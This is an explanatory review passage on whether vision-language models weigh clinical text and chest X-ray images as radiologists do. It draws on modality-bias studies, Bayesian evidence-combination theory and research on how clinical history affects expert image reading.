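# Do vision-language models weigh text and images as human experts do in high-stakes decisions?

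## Modality bias, expert judgement and what a match between them means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include chatbots that accept photographs and specialist systems for radiology. Each kind of input, here text or image, is called a modality. Developers propose VLMs for decisions that trained people already make using both images and written records. A radiologist, for example, reads a chest X-ray alongside the reason for the examination and the reports on earlier ones. The question is whether models weigh the two sources as these experts do, and whether they should. Most of the evidence is medical, and much of it concerns chest X-rays. Most experiments tested only models, so comparing them with experts often means piecing together separate studies.

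*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a normal chest radiograph. Given the film with its own text, a VLM correctly answered that there was no condition. When the researchers kept the film but swapped in the text of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, the model answered pneumonia. A radiologist given the same mismatched pair might look at the film again or call the ward to ask whose note it was. She might also give the note some weight, since pneumonia can be present before it shows on a film. So the model's change of answer isn't enough to prove a fault without knowing how strong the note was as evidence.

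### How a picture and a text become one input

*When Language Overrules* (2025) describes a typical VLM as an image encoder joined to a large language model by a learned interface. The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each roughly representing one patch. The interface converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same form as the tokens the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then processes the image and text tokens as one sequence and computes a probability for each possible next token of the answer. Nothing in this design marks the image as the primary evidence, and training determines how much each part of the sequence affects the answer.

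Training can favour language in two ways. The language model has usually learned from trillions of text tokens, and the vision encoder from a much smaller collection. The training objective also rewards the right next word however the model arrived at it. If "two" is the usual answer to "how many" questions, a model can score well on them without counting anything. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical analysis that traces reliance on text to the imbalance between text-only and paired training data. That is plausible, but the imbalance can't be the only cause of modality bias. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) tested four models on pictures with false captions, asking about either the picture or the caption. Two of the four, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy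 on the caption questions than on the picture questions, because the picture interfered with their answers.

### Two failures under one name

People use "modality bias" to mean two things. One is answering from the language prior, which means giving the answer the model would give without the image, based only on the question's wording and its training. The other is following text that someone has supplied when it contradicts the image.

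A model can score surprisingly well on image benchmarks using the language prior alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its input included no X-rays or misleading notes, so it could rely only on regularities in how people write such questions and answers.

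Supplied text needs a different test. In a conflict case, the text and the image support different answers. Text preference is the share of conflict cases in which a reader, human or machine, gives the answer the text supports. Deng and colleagues calculate a similar ratio but exclude answers that match neither source. If a model gives the text's answer in 60 of 100 conflict cases, the image's in 20 and another answer in 20, its text preference is 60%, but their ratio is 75%.

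*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that distinguish answers based on a model's prior expectations from answers that follow the supplied text. In one example, the picture shows a drone with eight propellers. Most drones have four, so "four" indicates reliance on the prior, "eight" indicates reliance on the picture, and a third number, given in the accompanying text, indicates reliance on that text. Across 11 open-weight models, 18–52% of answers matched the prior and 2–40% matched the supplied text. Within the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters cut text-following from 39.6% to 6.5%, but reduced answers from the prior only from 42.5% to 29.6%. The figures for the prior are probably too high. To qualify for the conflict test, a model had to give the typical answer both with a typical picture and with no picture, but it did not have to show that it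 could count eight propellers. The typical answer was also always option A, so a model that tended to choose A would appear to rely on its prior. The distinction still matters in practice, because better notes would help a model that follows supplied text but not one that ignores both the notes and the picture.

A model can use text a lot without showing either failure. Modality reliance is how much a reader's answer changes when one modality changes and the other stays fixed. Modality bias is reliance on one modality beyond what the evidence it carries warrants. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) show in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* that the two can differ widely. They measured how strongly four small open models leaned towards each answer with the text alone, with the image alone and with both, then estimated the weight each model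 put on each source. Two of the models weighted image evidence more heavily than text evidence on all three datasets. One of these, Qwen3.5-4B, still leaned towards the text on a set of real-world scenes. In that set, the passages stated an answer outright while the pictures needed interpreting, and for this model the text evidence was almost three times as strong as the image evidence.

The same caution applies to chest X-rays. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found that GPT-5 sorted normal from abnormal cases with 83% accuracy from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. A model with those scores should generally follow the text when the two disagree, as long as the text is as reliable as usual. That strategy does badly in an experiment that deliberately swaps in another patient's text. A strong preference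 for text in such experiments shows that the model relies on text, but calling this bias also requires knowing how often the text is wrong where the model will be used.

A model can also rely on the wrong part of the image. An answer is grounded when it depends on the part that carries the relevant evidence, which for pneumonia is the shadow in the lung, not the label in the corner of the film. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that two open models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on a common test of whether named objects are present when three quarters of the image tokens were deleted at random. The models may have barely used the image, or a random quarter of the tokens may still cover most objects. Random deletion can't show which explanation is right, but removing the region with the evidence could.

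### The text is not one thing

How much weight text deserves depends on where it came from. The wording of the question should carry no information about the patient, so an answer that changes between equivalent wordings is unstable. The 2026 study by Restrepo and colleagues put one task in four equivalent wordings and measured agreement between the answers by kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5 scored 0.75 and the small open model Janus-Pro scored 0.05.

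Clinical history deserves much more weight. Fever and cough make pneumonia more likely before anyone looks at the film, and the film doesn't show them. But the history on the request form may be a suspicion rather than a fact. An earlier report describes an earlier film, so it is good evidence about a long-standing enlarged heart but weak evidence about an infection that has had a month to clear.

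A colleague's suggestion is harder to weigh. If the colleague read the same film, the suggestion is a second reading of the same evidence, and its value depends on the colleague's skill. If the colleague relied mostly on the history, counting both the history and the suggestion counts the history twice. Retrieved documents, which software finds and attaches automatically, may concern the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. When the same researchers added five irrelevant earlier reports, on knees or brains for instance, the accuracy of the open model LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5's fell only from 86% to 84%.

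In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested three of these kinds of text on the same films, with each text rewritten to point to a wrong finding. On average, ten models abandoned 46% of their correct image-only answers after a misleading clinical indication, 61% after a misleading earlier report and 78% after a misleading preliminary note. This order is troubling because a preliminary note on the current film adds the least to what the film already shows. But the order may reflect how directly or confidently each text made its claim, which the study did not vary independently.

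### What counts as the expert's answer

In this comparison, expert judgement means the answer a trained person gives from the sources available in practice, and how that answer changes when the sources change. Datasets record the answer but rarely how it would change, such as what a radiologist would have concluded with a different referral note.

Experts sometimes read the same image differently, and a model cannot then match them both. *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia* reports that two radiologists who read the same films for pneumonia agreed on 85% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52, because most films were clear and readers of mostly clear films often agree by chance. Agreement between radiologists and other clinicians was similar, with a kappa of 0.51 on 1,373 films in *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting* and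 0.59 for normal against abnormal in *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*.

To score a model or an expert, researchers need a reference standard, the source they take as the correct answer. Biopsy or follow-up would be best, but for chest films the standard is very often a radiologist's report, from which software extracts labels. A radiologist who rechecked 240 such cases for Lee and colleagues overrode the label in 26 of them. The standard is also somewhat circular, because radiologists normally write their reports with the clinical history in front of them, so the labels already reflect whatever weight they gave to text. The 2025 study by Restrepo and colleagues also put the reports themselves into the prompt. A model that follows such a report will usually score as correct unless someone swaps the report for a different one.

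A model can match an expert in at least two ways. Decision agreement means that they give the same answer on a case. Reliance agreement means that they change their answers by similar amounts when the same input changes. Both differ from correctness, which is agreement with the patient's actual condition. The reference standard only approximates that condition. The invented cases below show how one of these three can occur without another.

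| Case | Decision agreement | Reliance agreement | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film shows pneumonia and the note reads "pneumonia". Both readers answer pneumonia. Without the note, the radiologist keeps her answer and the model drops its own. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The patient is healthy, the film is clear and the note reads "pneumonia". Both answer pneumonia. Without the note, both answer that the lungs are clear. | Yes | Yes | No |
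| The patient is healthy and the film has a faint shadow. The note raises the radiologist's probability of pneumonia from 40% to 60% and the model's from 20% to 40%. Only the radiologist answers pneumonia. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The patient is healthy, the film is clear and the note reads "pneumonia". The radiologist goes along with the note. The model answers from the film with or without it. | No | No | Yes |

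An accuracy score measures only the last column. The text-only model that beat radiologists on the chest X-ray benchmark did well there, but it could not have had reliance agreement with them on the image because it never received one. The healthy patients in the table also show that copying an expert's reliance is a good goal only where that reliance is warranted.

### Why high stakes change the question

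Accuracy counts every error equally, but some medical errors do more harm than others. Suppose missing a pneumonia does harm M and treating a healthy patient does harm F. If the probability of pneumonia is p, withholding treatment has an expected harm of pM and giving it has an expected harm of (1 − p)F. Treatment is better when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, the threshold is 10%. A misleading note that raises a reader's estimate from 5% to 15% then leads to treatment, even though the reader would call pneumonia unlikely at both values.

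The direction of an error therefore matters as well as its frequency. Two models with the same preference for text can do very different amounts of harm if one mostly follows text that raises false alarms and the other mostly follows text that falsely reassures. There is also no neutral way to trade one kind of error against the other. *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia* describes a rule, based on temperature and blood oxygen, that would spare almost two thirds of patients an X-ray and would miss a third of the pneumonia visible on the films. Two competent doctors could disagree about whether that is a good rule, because the answer depends on how much worse they think it is to miss a pneumonia than to take an unnecessary X-ray. A model and an expert may likewise weigh the evidence identically and still disagree on the decision.

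Average accuracy also hides errors on conflict cases when those cases are rare. If the note and the film disagree in 20 of 1,000 examinations, and the film is right in 15 of those, a model that always follows the note loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy by getting those 15 wrong. Few people would notice that in a benchmark table. Yet the 20 conflicts are the cases where it was worth having both sources, since either source alone would have led to the same answer in the other 980.

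A model can also be right for a reason that will not last. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, point to earlier medical classifiers that recognised scanner artefacts, or signs of how staff acquired the image, that happened to correlate with disease. Such a classifier does well at a hospital that sends its sickest patients to one scanner, and loses that advantage when the hospital replaces the machine. A VLM that gets pneumonia right by repeating the referral note has the same weakness, because it is right only when the note is. If a patient's image is paired with someone else's note, the model will repeat the other person's diagnosis.

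## How much weight text and image deserve: the theory of combining evidence

A referral note that mentions pneumonia should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the patient has it. How much depends on how often doctors write such notes about patients who have pneumonia and how often about patients who don't. Likewise, the weight of a finding on the X-ray depends on how often it appears in each group. An ideal observer is a theoretical reader that knows these frequencies and combines all the evidence by the rules of probability. No doctor or model is an ideal observer, but without that standard it is hard to say what "too much" reliance on text would mean.

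### Adding up the evidence

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a patient has the disease divided by the probability that she doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up in patients with the disease than in patients without it (Deeks and Altman, 2004, *Diagnostic tests 4*).

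A hypothetical patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone considers her history or chest X-ray. A history like hers occurs in 40% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Her X-ray is clear, which is true of 8% of patients with pneumonia and 80% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 0.1. Her odds of pneumonia are now 1/9 × 4 × 0.1, or 0.044, which is a probability of about 4%.

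Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after the evidence = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio of the text + log likelihood ratio of the image

For this patient, in natural logarithms, the sum is −2.20 + 1.39 − 2.30 = −3.11, which is again a probability of 4%. The order of the terms makes no difference, so an ideal observer reaches the same answer whether it starts with the note or the film. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, says that these ratios stay the same when the disease becomes more or less common. The same history therefore raises a patient's probability of disease from 10% to 31% in one clinic and from 1% to 4% in another where the disease is rarer.

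A biased reader multiplies each source's term by a weight other than one. Suppose the reader gives the text a weight of 1.5 and the image a weight of 0.5. The sum becomes −2.20 + 2.08 − 1.15 = −1.27, a probability of about 22%. This is above the earlier treatment threshold of 10%, so the patient gets antibiotics that the ideal observer would have withheld. Overweighting the text alone gives 8%, which is still under the threshold, while underweighting the image alone gives 12%. Underweighting the image has the larger effect because the film was the stronger evidence.

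In practice, doctors can also order another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease, one above which testing is worthwhile and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. Depending on where those lie, the mistaken 22% might lead to a further scan instead of a prescription. The scan would do less harm, but correct weights would have avoided it.

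We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much GPT-5 should trust the text. In the study by Restrepo and colleagues, the model was 83% accurate from the text alone and 67% accurate from the image alone. If half the patients are abnormal and the model is equally accurate on normal and abnormal patients, those accuracies correspond to likelihood ratios of 4.9 and 2.0. When text and image disagree, the odds are then 2.4 to 1 that the text is right, a probability of about 71%. This calculation assumes that the text and film come from the same patient, that the two sources err independently and that every film is equally informative. A reader who could tell when a film was unusually clear would sometimes do better to follow the image.

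### How people combine two senses

Psychologists have used the ideal observer for decades to study how people combine their senses. In an experiment by Ernst and Banks (2002), four people judged the height of a raised bar by sight, by touch or by both. The researchers measured the precision of touch alone and of sight alone, at four levels of noise in the picture, and used these measurements to predict how people would combine the two. The best way to combine two independent noisy estimates is to average them, weighting each in proportion to one over its variance. If touch has four times the variance of sight, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2.

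To measure how much weight people gave each sense, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights of a bar differ by up to 6 mm, which none of the four people noticed. By touch, people could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's height. By sight, they could detect a difference of 4% with a clean picture and 20% with the noisiest one. Given these thresholds, the weight on sight should fall from about 0.8 to about 0.15 as the picture gets noisier, and people's actual weights followed this prediction closely. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted within the one second that each bar was in view.

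*Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization* (Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin, 2003) found that people only partly follow the optimal rule. Ten people judged the position of an event that they both saw and heard, with the sight and the sound three degrees apart. As the picture got noisier, the average weight on vision fell from about 0.8 to roughly 0.5. The rule predicts a fall, but people consistently relied on vision more than it prescribes. The researchers could reproduce this bias by adding a prior that makes an observer overrate the precision of its own eyesight, but they estimated that prior from the same data, so the good fit is only weak evidence for it. Even in a task that people practise all their lives, matching people is a different goal from matching the ideal observer.

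The weights in these experiments are on a different scale from those in the pneumonia example. Someone estimating a height averages two numbers, so the weights add up to one and the more reliable sense gets the larger weight. When the choice is between two answers, as in the pneumonia example, the likelihood ratio already accounts for reliability. A blurred film has a ratio near 1, so its logarithm is near 0 and barely changes the sum. Each source should therefore get a weight of one, however unreliable it is.

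Ernst and Banks also expected people to stop averaging two sources that disagree a lot and to discount one of them instead. They couldn't test this because their seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%. A note about the wrong patient is a much bigger discrepancy. An ideal observer that allowed for such mix-ups would trust a note less when a good film strongly contradicted it, which is impossible with fixed weights.

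### Fitting the weights to models

Barua and colleagues based their test of four small VLMs on this theory. They assembled 2,765 conflict cases: 1,000 questions about scanned documents, 1,000 about photographs and 765 about real-world scenes such as streets. In one, the scan shows invoice number 100001, but the accompanying passage gives 52479. In another, a green traffic light comes with a passage about red ones.

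Besides measuring each model's lean towards the text's answer with the text alone, the image alone and both, they measured it with only the question. The lean is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, averaged over tokens so that a long answer isn't at a disadvantage. The lean from the question alone is the prior, π_0. Subtracting it from the text-only lean leaves the text evidence, e_T, and subtracting it from the image-only lean leaves the image evidence, e_V. Their model of the lean with both sources present, s_J, is

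s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0

A positive s_J means the model favors the text's answer. The weights on text and image are β_T and β_V, and both would be 1 if the model combined the two sources as independent evidence without discounting either.

A good test needs evidence of varying strength. The researchers blurred each image at six levels, from sharp to unrecognisable, and replaced the passage's words with random ones at six levels, from none to all. Combining these levels gave 36 conditions per case. They fitted the two weights using only the 11 conditions in which at most one source was damaged, then predicted the other 25 on cases they had not used for fitting.

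The equation accounted for 80–86% of the variation in the lean (R² of 0.80 to 0.86) for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows whichever source sways the model more on its own, and ignores the other, had an R² 0.22 to 0.35 lower, so these models blend the two. Setting both weights to 1 lowered R² by 0.14 to 0.32. Adding a term that lets the strength of one source change the weight on the other raised it by at most 0.001. A random forest, which can learn complicated interactions, raised it by no more than 0.015 in a separate comparison. This is some evidence that the models don't do the discounting that Ernst and Banks expected of people. If a model gave a passage less weight whenever a clear picture contradicted it, the equation should have needed an interaction term.

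Weights from the blur experiment also predicted results for other kinds of damage almost as well as newly fitted weights did, with R² within 0.021. Barua and colleagues tested this by blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages to be less and less informative. The first version of one passage described a skier with the brand Rossignol clearly visible on the skis, and the last mentioned a skier but no brand. The ranges below span the three datasets.

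| Model | Text weight divided by image weight | Text evidence divided by image evidence, undamaged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight than text, but it followed the text on the real-world scenes because the text evidence was stronger. In the fit, its average text evidence was 4.77 and its average image evidence was −1.65. Multiplied by their weights of 0.48 and 0.71, these contribute +2.27 and −1.17. Adding a small prior of −0.10 gives a total of about +1.0, or odds of 2.7 to 1 for the text's answer. On scanned documents, the images were much more informative to the same model. The contributions there were +2.36 and −2.48, which nearly cancel, and the model leaned slightly towards the image. So the preference changed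 between datasets mainly because the strength of the evidence changed.

The text-heavy weights may also be specific to small models. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1.03 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and between 0.80 and 0.90 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3. Some of the smaller models' text bias disappeared when the researchers fitted the weights to averages instead of individual cases.

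These measurements call for some caution. Shown the image alone, the models favoured the answer it was supposed to support in only 69–91% of cases. In the rest, the text and image did not really conflict for the model, though a simple count of text-matching answers would still have included these cases. When the models could reason before picking an option, their choice agreed with the sign of s_J in 75–82% of the cases where the choice was stable. The lean is therefore a decent but imperfect proxy for the answer a user would get.

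### Retrieved documents

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, ran a similar test on models that receive retrieved documents along with a picture. They asked four open models 2,000 questions about objects, colours and positions in everyday photographs. In the conflict condition, the document named a close alternative to what the picture showed, such as a similar colour. To measure the text's effect, they replaced the picture with a blank grey image and subtracted the model's preference when it had a blank image and no document. They also asked each question with the two options in both orders. They estimated the measurement noise from the difference between the two versions and used it to correct the weights, which noise would otherwise push towards zero.

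A model can fail through Knowledge Inertia, giving text more weight than images, or through Sensory Capture, the reverse. By this definition, both LLaVA models showed Knowledge Inertia, with text-to-image weight ratios of 1.32 and 1.23. InternVL3 showed Sensory Capture, at 0.68, and Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced, at 0.94.

The names make the imbalance sound larger than it was. Every weight was below one, so even the LLaVA models gave the text less influence alongside the picture than they gave it alone, though they discounted the picture more. With the smaller LLaVA model's weights, the invented patient's probability of pneumonia would be about 8%, and with InternVL3's it would be about 3%. Both are under the treatment threshold and not far from the correct 4%. These figures are only illustrative, because the weights come from questions about buses and animals, but the worked example's weights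 of 1.5 and 0.5 are far more lopsided than any that either study measured.

An answer that matches the text can also come from a bias toward that answer. Basavaraj and Chandel controlled for this with 816 matched pairs. For example, one case in a pair might combine a picture of a cat with a document about a dog, and the other a picture of a dog with a document about a cat. A model that follows the text answers "dog" and then "cat", and one that follows the image answers "cat" and then "dog". A model that answers "dog" both times may just be biased toward "dog", but a test that used only the first case would count it as following the text.

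| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Followed the text in both | Followed the image in both | Gave the same answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 15% | 52% | 33% |

Basavaraj and Chandel attribute the last column to a prior preference for one concept, which probably overstates the role of preference. If the dog is in plain view and the cat is half hidden, a model with perfectly balanced weights could follow the document about the hidden cat, ignore the document about the obvious dog, and answer "dog" twice. Still, 28% to 41% of pairs is a lot, and experiments that set text against images in only one direction cannot detect this pattern.

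The study also tested a simple repair in which the system used the answer from the image alone whenever removing the documents changed its answer. This raised accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points when the documents were false, but lowered it by 47 to 53 points, from at least 95%, when the documents were correct and the image was heavily blurred. As the theory predicts, giving the image more weight helps only when the image is reliable enough to justify it.

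### A weight of one is not a correct answer

Both studies compare a model with itself. A weight of 1 means that a source affects the model as much in combination as it does alone, but the model can misjudge the source badly in both settings. Suppose a model treats every history like the invented patient's as if its likelihood ratio were 50 instead of 4, which would put the patient's probability of pneumonia at 36% instead of 4%. If the model does this both with and without the film, its text weight is exactly 1, and neither method would detect the error. Researchers would need patient records with confirmed diagnoses to detect this kind of modality bias, because they would have to compare the model's response to a history with how often that history really accompanies pneumonia.

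A related problem is calibration, meaning whether answers that a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Under difficult conditions, such as blurred pictures or misleading documents, Basavaraj and Chandel found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 16 to 30 percentage points. A fitted equation can predict such a model's behaviour very well but give a doctor little guidance on how to use the model's probabilities. The researchers also ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its interface didn't provide token probabilities, so they couldn't estimate how it weighs text and images.

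Neither study tested expert work or had people do the tasks. Reading an invoice number or naming the colour of a bus takes no training. The weights also might not carry over to X-rays, since they differed between datasets even within one model. The text-to-image ratio of Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs. Researchers could fit the same equation to radiologists' probability estimates from the X-ray alone, the note alone and both together.

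### When the text was written from the image

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent. For history and film, this means that among patients with pneumonia, those with a typical history are just as likely as the others to have a clear film, and the same holds among patients without pneumonia. That is sometimes a reasonable approximation, but independence is clearly false for a film and a radiologist's report on that film.

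If the invented patient had a more alarming history, with a likelihood ratio of 20, she would be at 18% even with her clear film, so she should get treatment. A report that describes the film as clear would add little, because it mostly repeats what the reader has already seen. If, among films that look clear to this reader, radiologists call 90% clear when the patient has pneumonia and 98% when she doesn't, the report's ratio, given the film, is 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, and she stays at about 17%. Taken alone, the report might have a ratio of 0.1, like the film, and a reader who multiplied that in would arrive at 2% and send her home. This mistake counts the film twice, and a reader can make it even with both weights at exactly one.

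The same thing happens with laboratory tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how, when two tests depend positively on each other, the second detects more of the disease among people who tested positive on the first and less among those who tested negative. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out that dependence matters even more when one result determines who gets the next test. This applies to chest films, because doctors order them based on the patient's history. Researchers can check for dependence rather than assume independence. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes a statistical test for doing so when a gold standard establishes who has the disease.

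Dependence also changes the ideal weights. If two equally strong sources have normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, the correct weight on each is 1/(1 + ρ). Independent sources therefore get a weight of 1 each, while two copies of the same source get a half each, so that together they count once. The weights below one in both studies could therefore be partly sensible. Basavaraj and Chandel built many of their documents from captions, which normally describe the picture they accompany. A model that had learned this should give text and picture less than full weight when it has both. Neither study varied the stated source of the text, so we can't tell whether this explains the weights. An experiment could test it by presenting identical words once as a report on the accompanying film and once as an independent finding, then comparing the weights.

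A model that reads films poorly should still follow a skilled radiologist's report almost completely, at least when the report is about the right film. The report then contains most of the information in the film, and the model's own impression adds little. The mistake is to treat agreement between the report and that impression as confirmation.

A reader can also count a note twice when there is no second document. The ideal observer's likelihood ratio for a film doesn't depend on what the reader has been told. But if a radiologist reads "fever and cough" and then sees a shadow she would otherwise have dismissed, the note raises her estimate once directly and again through the shadow. Asking her afterwards how much weight she gave the note would miss the second effect, because to her it looks like evidence from the film.

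## How written context changes what experts see in images

A doctor's note can help a radiologist find an abnormality on a film that she would have missed, or make her see one that isn't there. It can also make her more willing to report a faint shadow she would have noticed anyway. Since at least 1963, researchers have studied these effects by asking experts to read the same images with and without the accompanying text.

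### The benefit of clinical history

*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read tests twice, once with clinical information and once without. Readers were generally more accurate with the information, and no study found that it significantly reduced accuracy. The gain was smaller in the ten studies that used patients' actual information than in the six that used plausible but invented information.

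That difference makes sense because an invented history can be clearer and more relevant than what doctors write on real request forms. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Lacson and colleagues that compared the requests for 315 CT and MRI scans with the doctors' notes. In 43% of cases, the request had gaps or errors that could have affected the reading. The smaller gain is therefore probably closer to what happens in hospitals.

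Two newer reviews mostly agree with Loy and Irwig. Castillo and colleagues conclude from 20 studies that clinical information makes reports more accurate, although the median study scored only 4 out of 9 for quality. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes Yapp and colleagues' review of 22 studies, in which performance with clinical histories improved in 15, didn't change significantly in six and got worse in one. The three reviews probably share many of the older studies, so their findings are not independent.

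Some of the studies measured sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases a reader calls abnormal, and specificity, the share of normal cases a reader calls normal. In one study that Castillo and colleagues review, Sarwar and colleagues asked seven readers to look for subtle fractures in 226 foot X-rays. When the readers got a drawing of where the foot hurt in addition to the written history, their sensitivity rose from 67% to 73%, while their specificity barely changed, from 93% to 94%.

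*Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* reports a larger gain. Three radiologists read scans of 84 patients, and their accuracy in detecting primary tumours rose from 77% to 87% when they had the clinical history. Sensitivity rose from 73% to 83%, and specificity stayed above 90%. But 64 of the patients had a known cancer, so any history that named the cancer would have revealed part of the answer.

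The benefit of written context also depends on how much the image shows. Mullins and colleagues, cited in the review by Castillo and colleagues, found that radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT when the scan request mentioned signs of a stroke and 38% when it didn't. On MRI, they detected about 95% either way. The two groups of requests were for different patients, so some of the gap on CT may reflect how obvious the strokes were. Still, an ideal observer would show the same pattern, because early strokes are much easier to see on MRI, so the text adds little there.

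Other studies found little or no benefit. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 study by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists scored 77% on plain X-rays without the history and 80% when they reread the same films with it five months later. Practice could account for part of even this small gain. Cooperstein and colleagues gave five readers a general history with 247 chest X-rays and found no significant effect. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* cites a similar result for abdominal CT.

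A clinical history seems to help most when it tells the reader where to look. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger gave seven readers 50 X-rays of injured limbs, first with a simple description such as "injured hand" and then with the exact site of the symptoms. Correct readings rose from 253 to 281 out of 350. In an apparent exception, von Kummer and colleagues found that telling six readers which side of a patient's body was weak made no significant difference to how they read 45 head CTs. However, the readers saw each scan again after only 30 minutes, so they could easily have remembered their first answer.

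### Better perception or a lower threshold

Higher sensitivity doesn't prove that a reader sees more, because she can also catch more disease by calling more films abnormal. Suppose a radiologist reads the films of 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without it, and this is what she sees:

| Appearance of the film | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Definite shadow | 50 | 5 |
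| Faint shadow | 30 | 25 |
| No shadow | 20 | 70 |

With no history, she calls only the definite shadows abnormal, so her sensitivity is 50% and her specificity is 95%. If every request then includes fever and cough, she might start calling the faint shadows abnormal too. Her sensitivity would rise to 80% and her specificity would fall to 70%, although she sees the same things as before. Suppose instead that the doctor writes on each request where in the lung the crackles were heard. By looking there, she recognises 20 of the 30 faint shadows in the patients with pneumonia as definite. If she still calls only the definite shadows abnormal, her sensitivity is 70% and her specificity stays at 95%.

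To tell these changes apart, researchers often use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal case more suspicious than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the area stays at 0.805 when she lowers her threshold and rises to 0.835 when she sees better. In a study by Song and colleagues, eight readers' average area rose from 0.75 to 0.84 when they had the clinical history.

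However, a larger area doesn't prove better perception either, because the history is also evidence. If fever is more common in patients with pneumonia, a reader who sees nothing new in the films can still rank the patients better by being more suspicious of those with a fever, as an ideal observer would. This gain is real, but it comes from the text, so a doctor who already knew about the fever would learn nothing from it.

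Berbaum and colleagues (1994) varied when readers got the history, to separate its effect on how they search a film from its value as evidence about the patient. According to Castillo and colleagues, nine readers viewed 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children under three conditions: no history, a history before viewing, and the same history after viewing. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.675, 0.745 and 0.693, respectively. Giving the history afterwards produced only about a quarter of the gain, and that improvement wasn't statistically significant. The history should have helped equally at either time if it only added evidence about the patient, so most of the benefit probably came from a better search of the film, although some readers may just have been reluctant to revise an opinion already formed.

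*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* points out a different problem with comparing readings made with and without a history. The history can look helpful even when it makes the final diagnosis worse, because readers may over- or underinterpret the image and then combine it badly with the history. The paper proposes measuring the combined accuracy of history and test, and comparing the results when readers know the history and when they don't.

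This matters because the referring doctor usually knows the history too. The invented patient from the previous section had a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone considered her history, which had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose her film has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The correct probability is then about 8%, below the 10% treatment threshold. But if the radiologist mixes the history into the report, the report has a ratio of 0.8 (4 × 0.2). A doctor who thinks the report reflects only the film will multiply by the history's ratio again, get 26%, and treat the patient. The radiologist's own estimate was right, but she and the doctor both counted the history.

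### Misleading histories and earlier reports

A patient history that suggests an abnormality can help readers find it when it is present, but can also lead them to report it when it is absent. In an experiment by Doubilet and Herman (1981), which Castillo and colleagues review, readers looked at seven chest X-rays containing eight subtle abnormalities. They found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it suggested the abnormality. They also made nine false-positive findings, all suggested by the history. Seven films are too few to tell how often this happens in practice.

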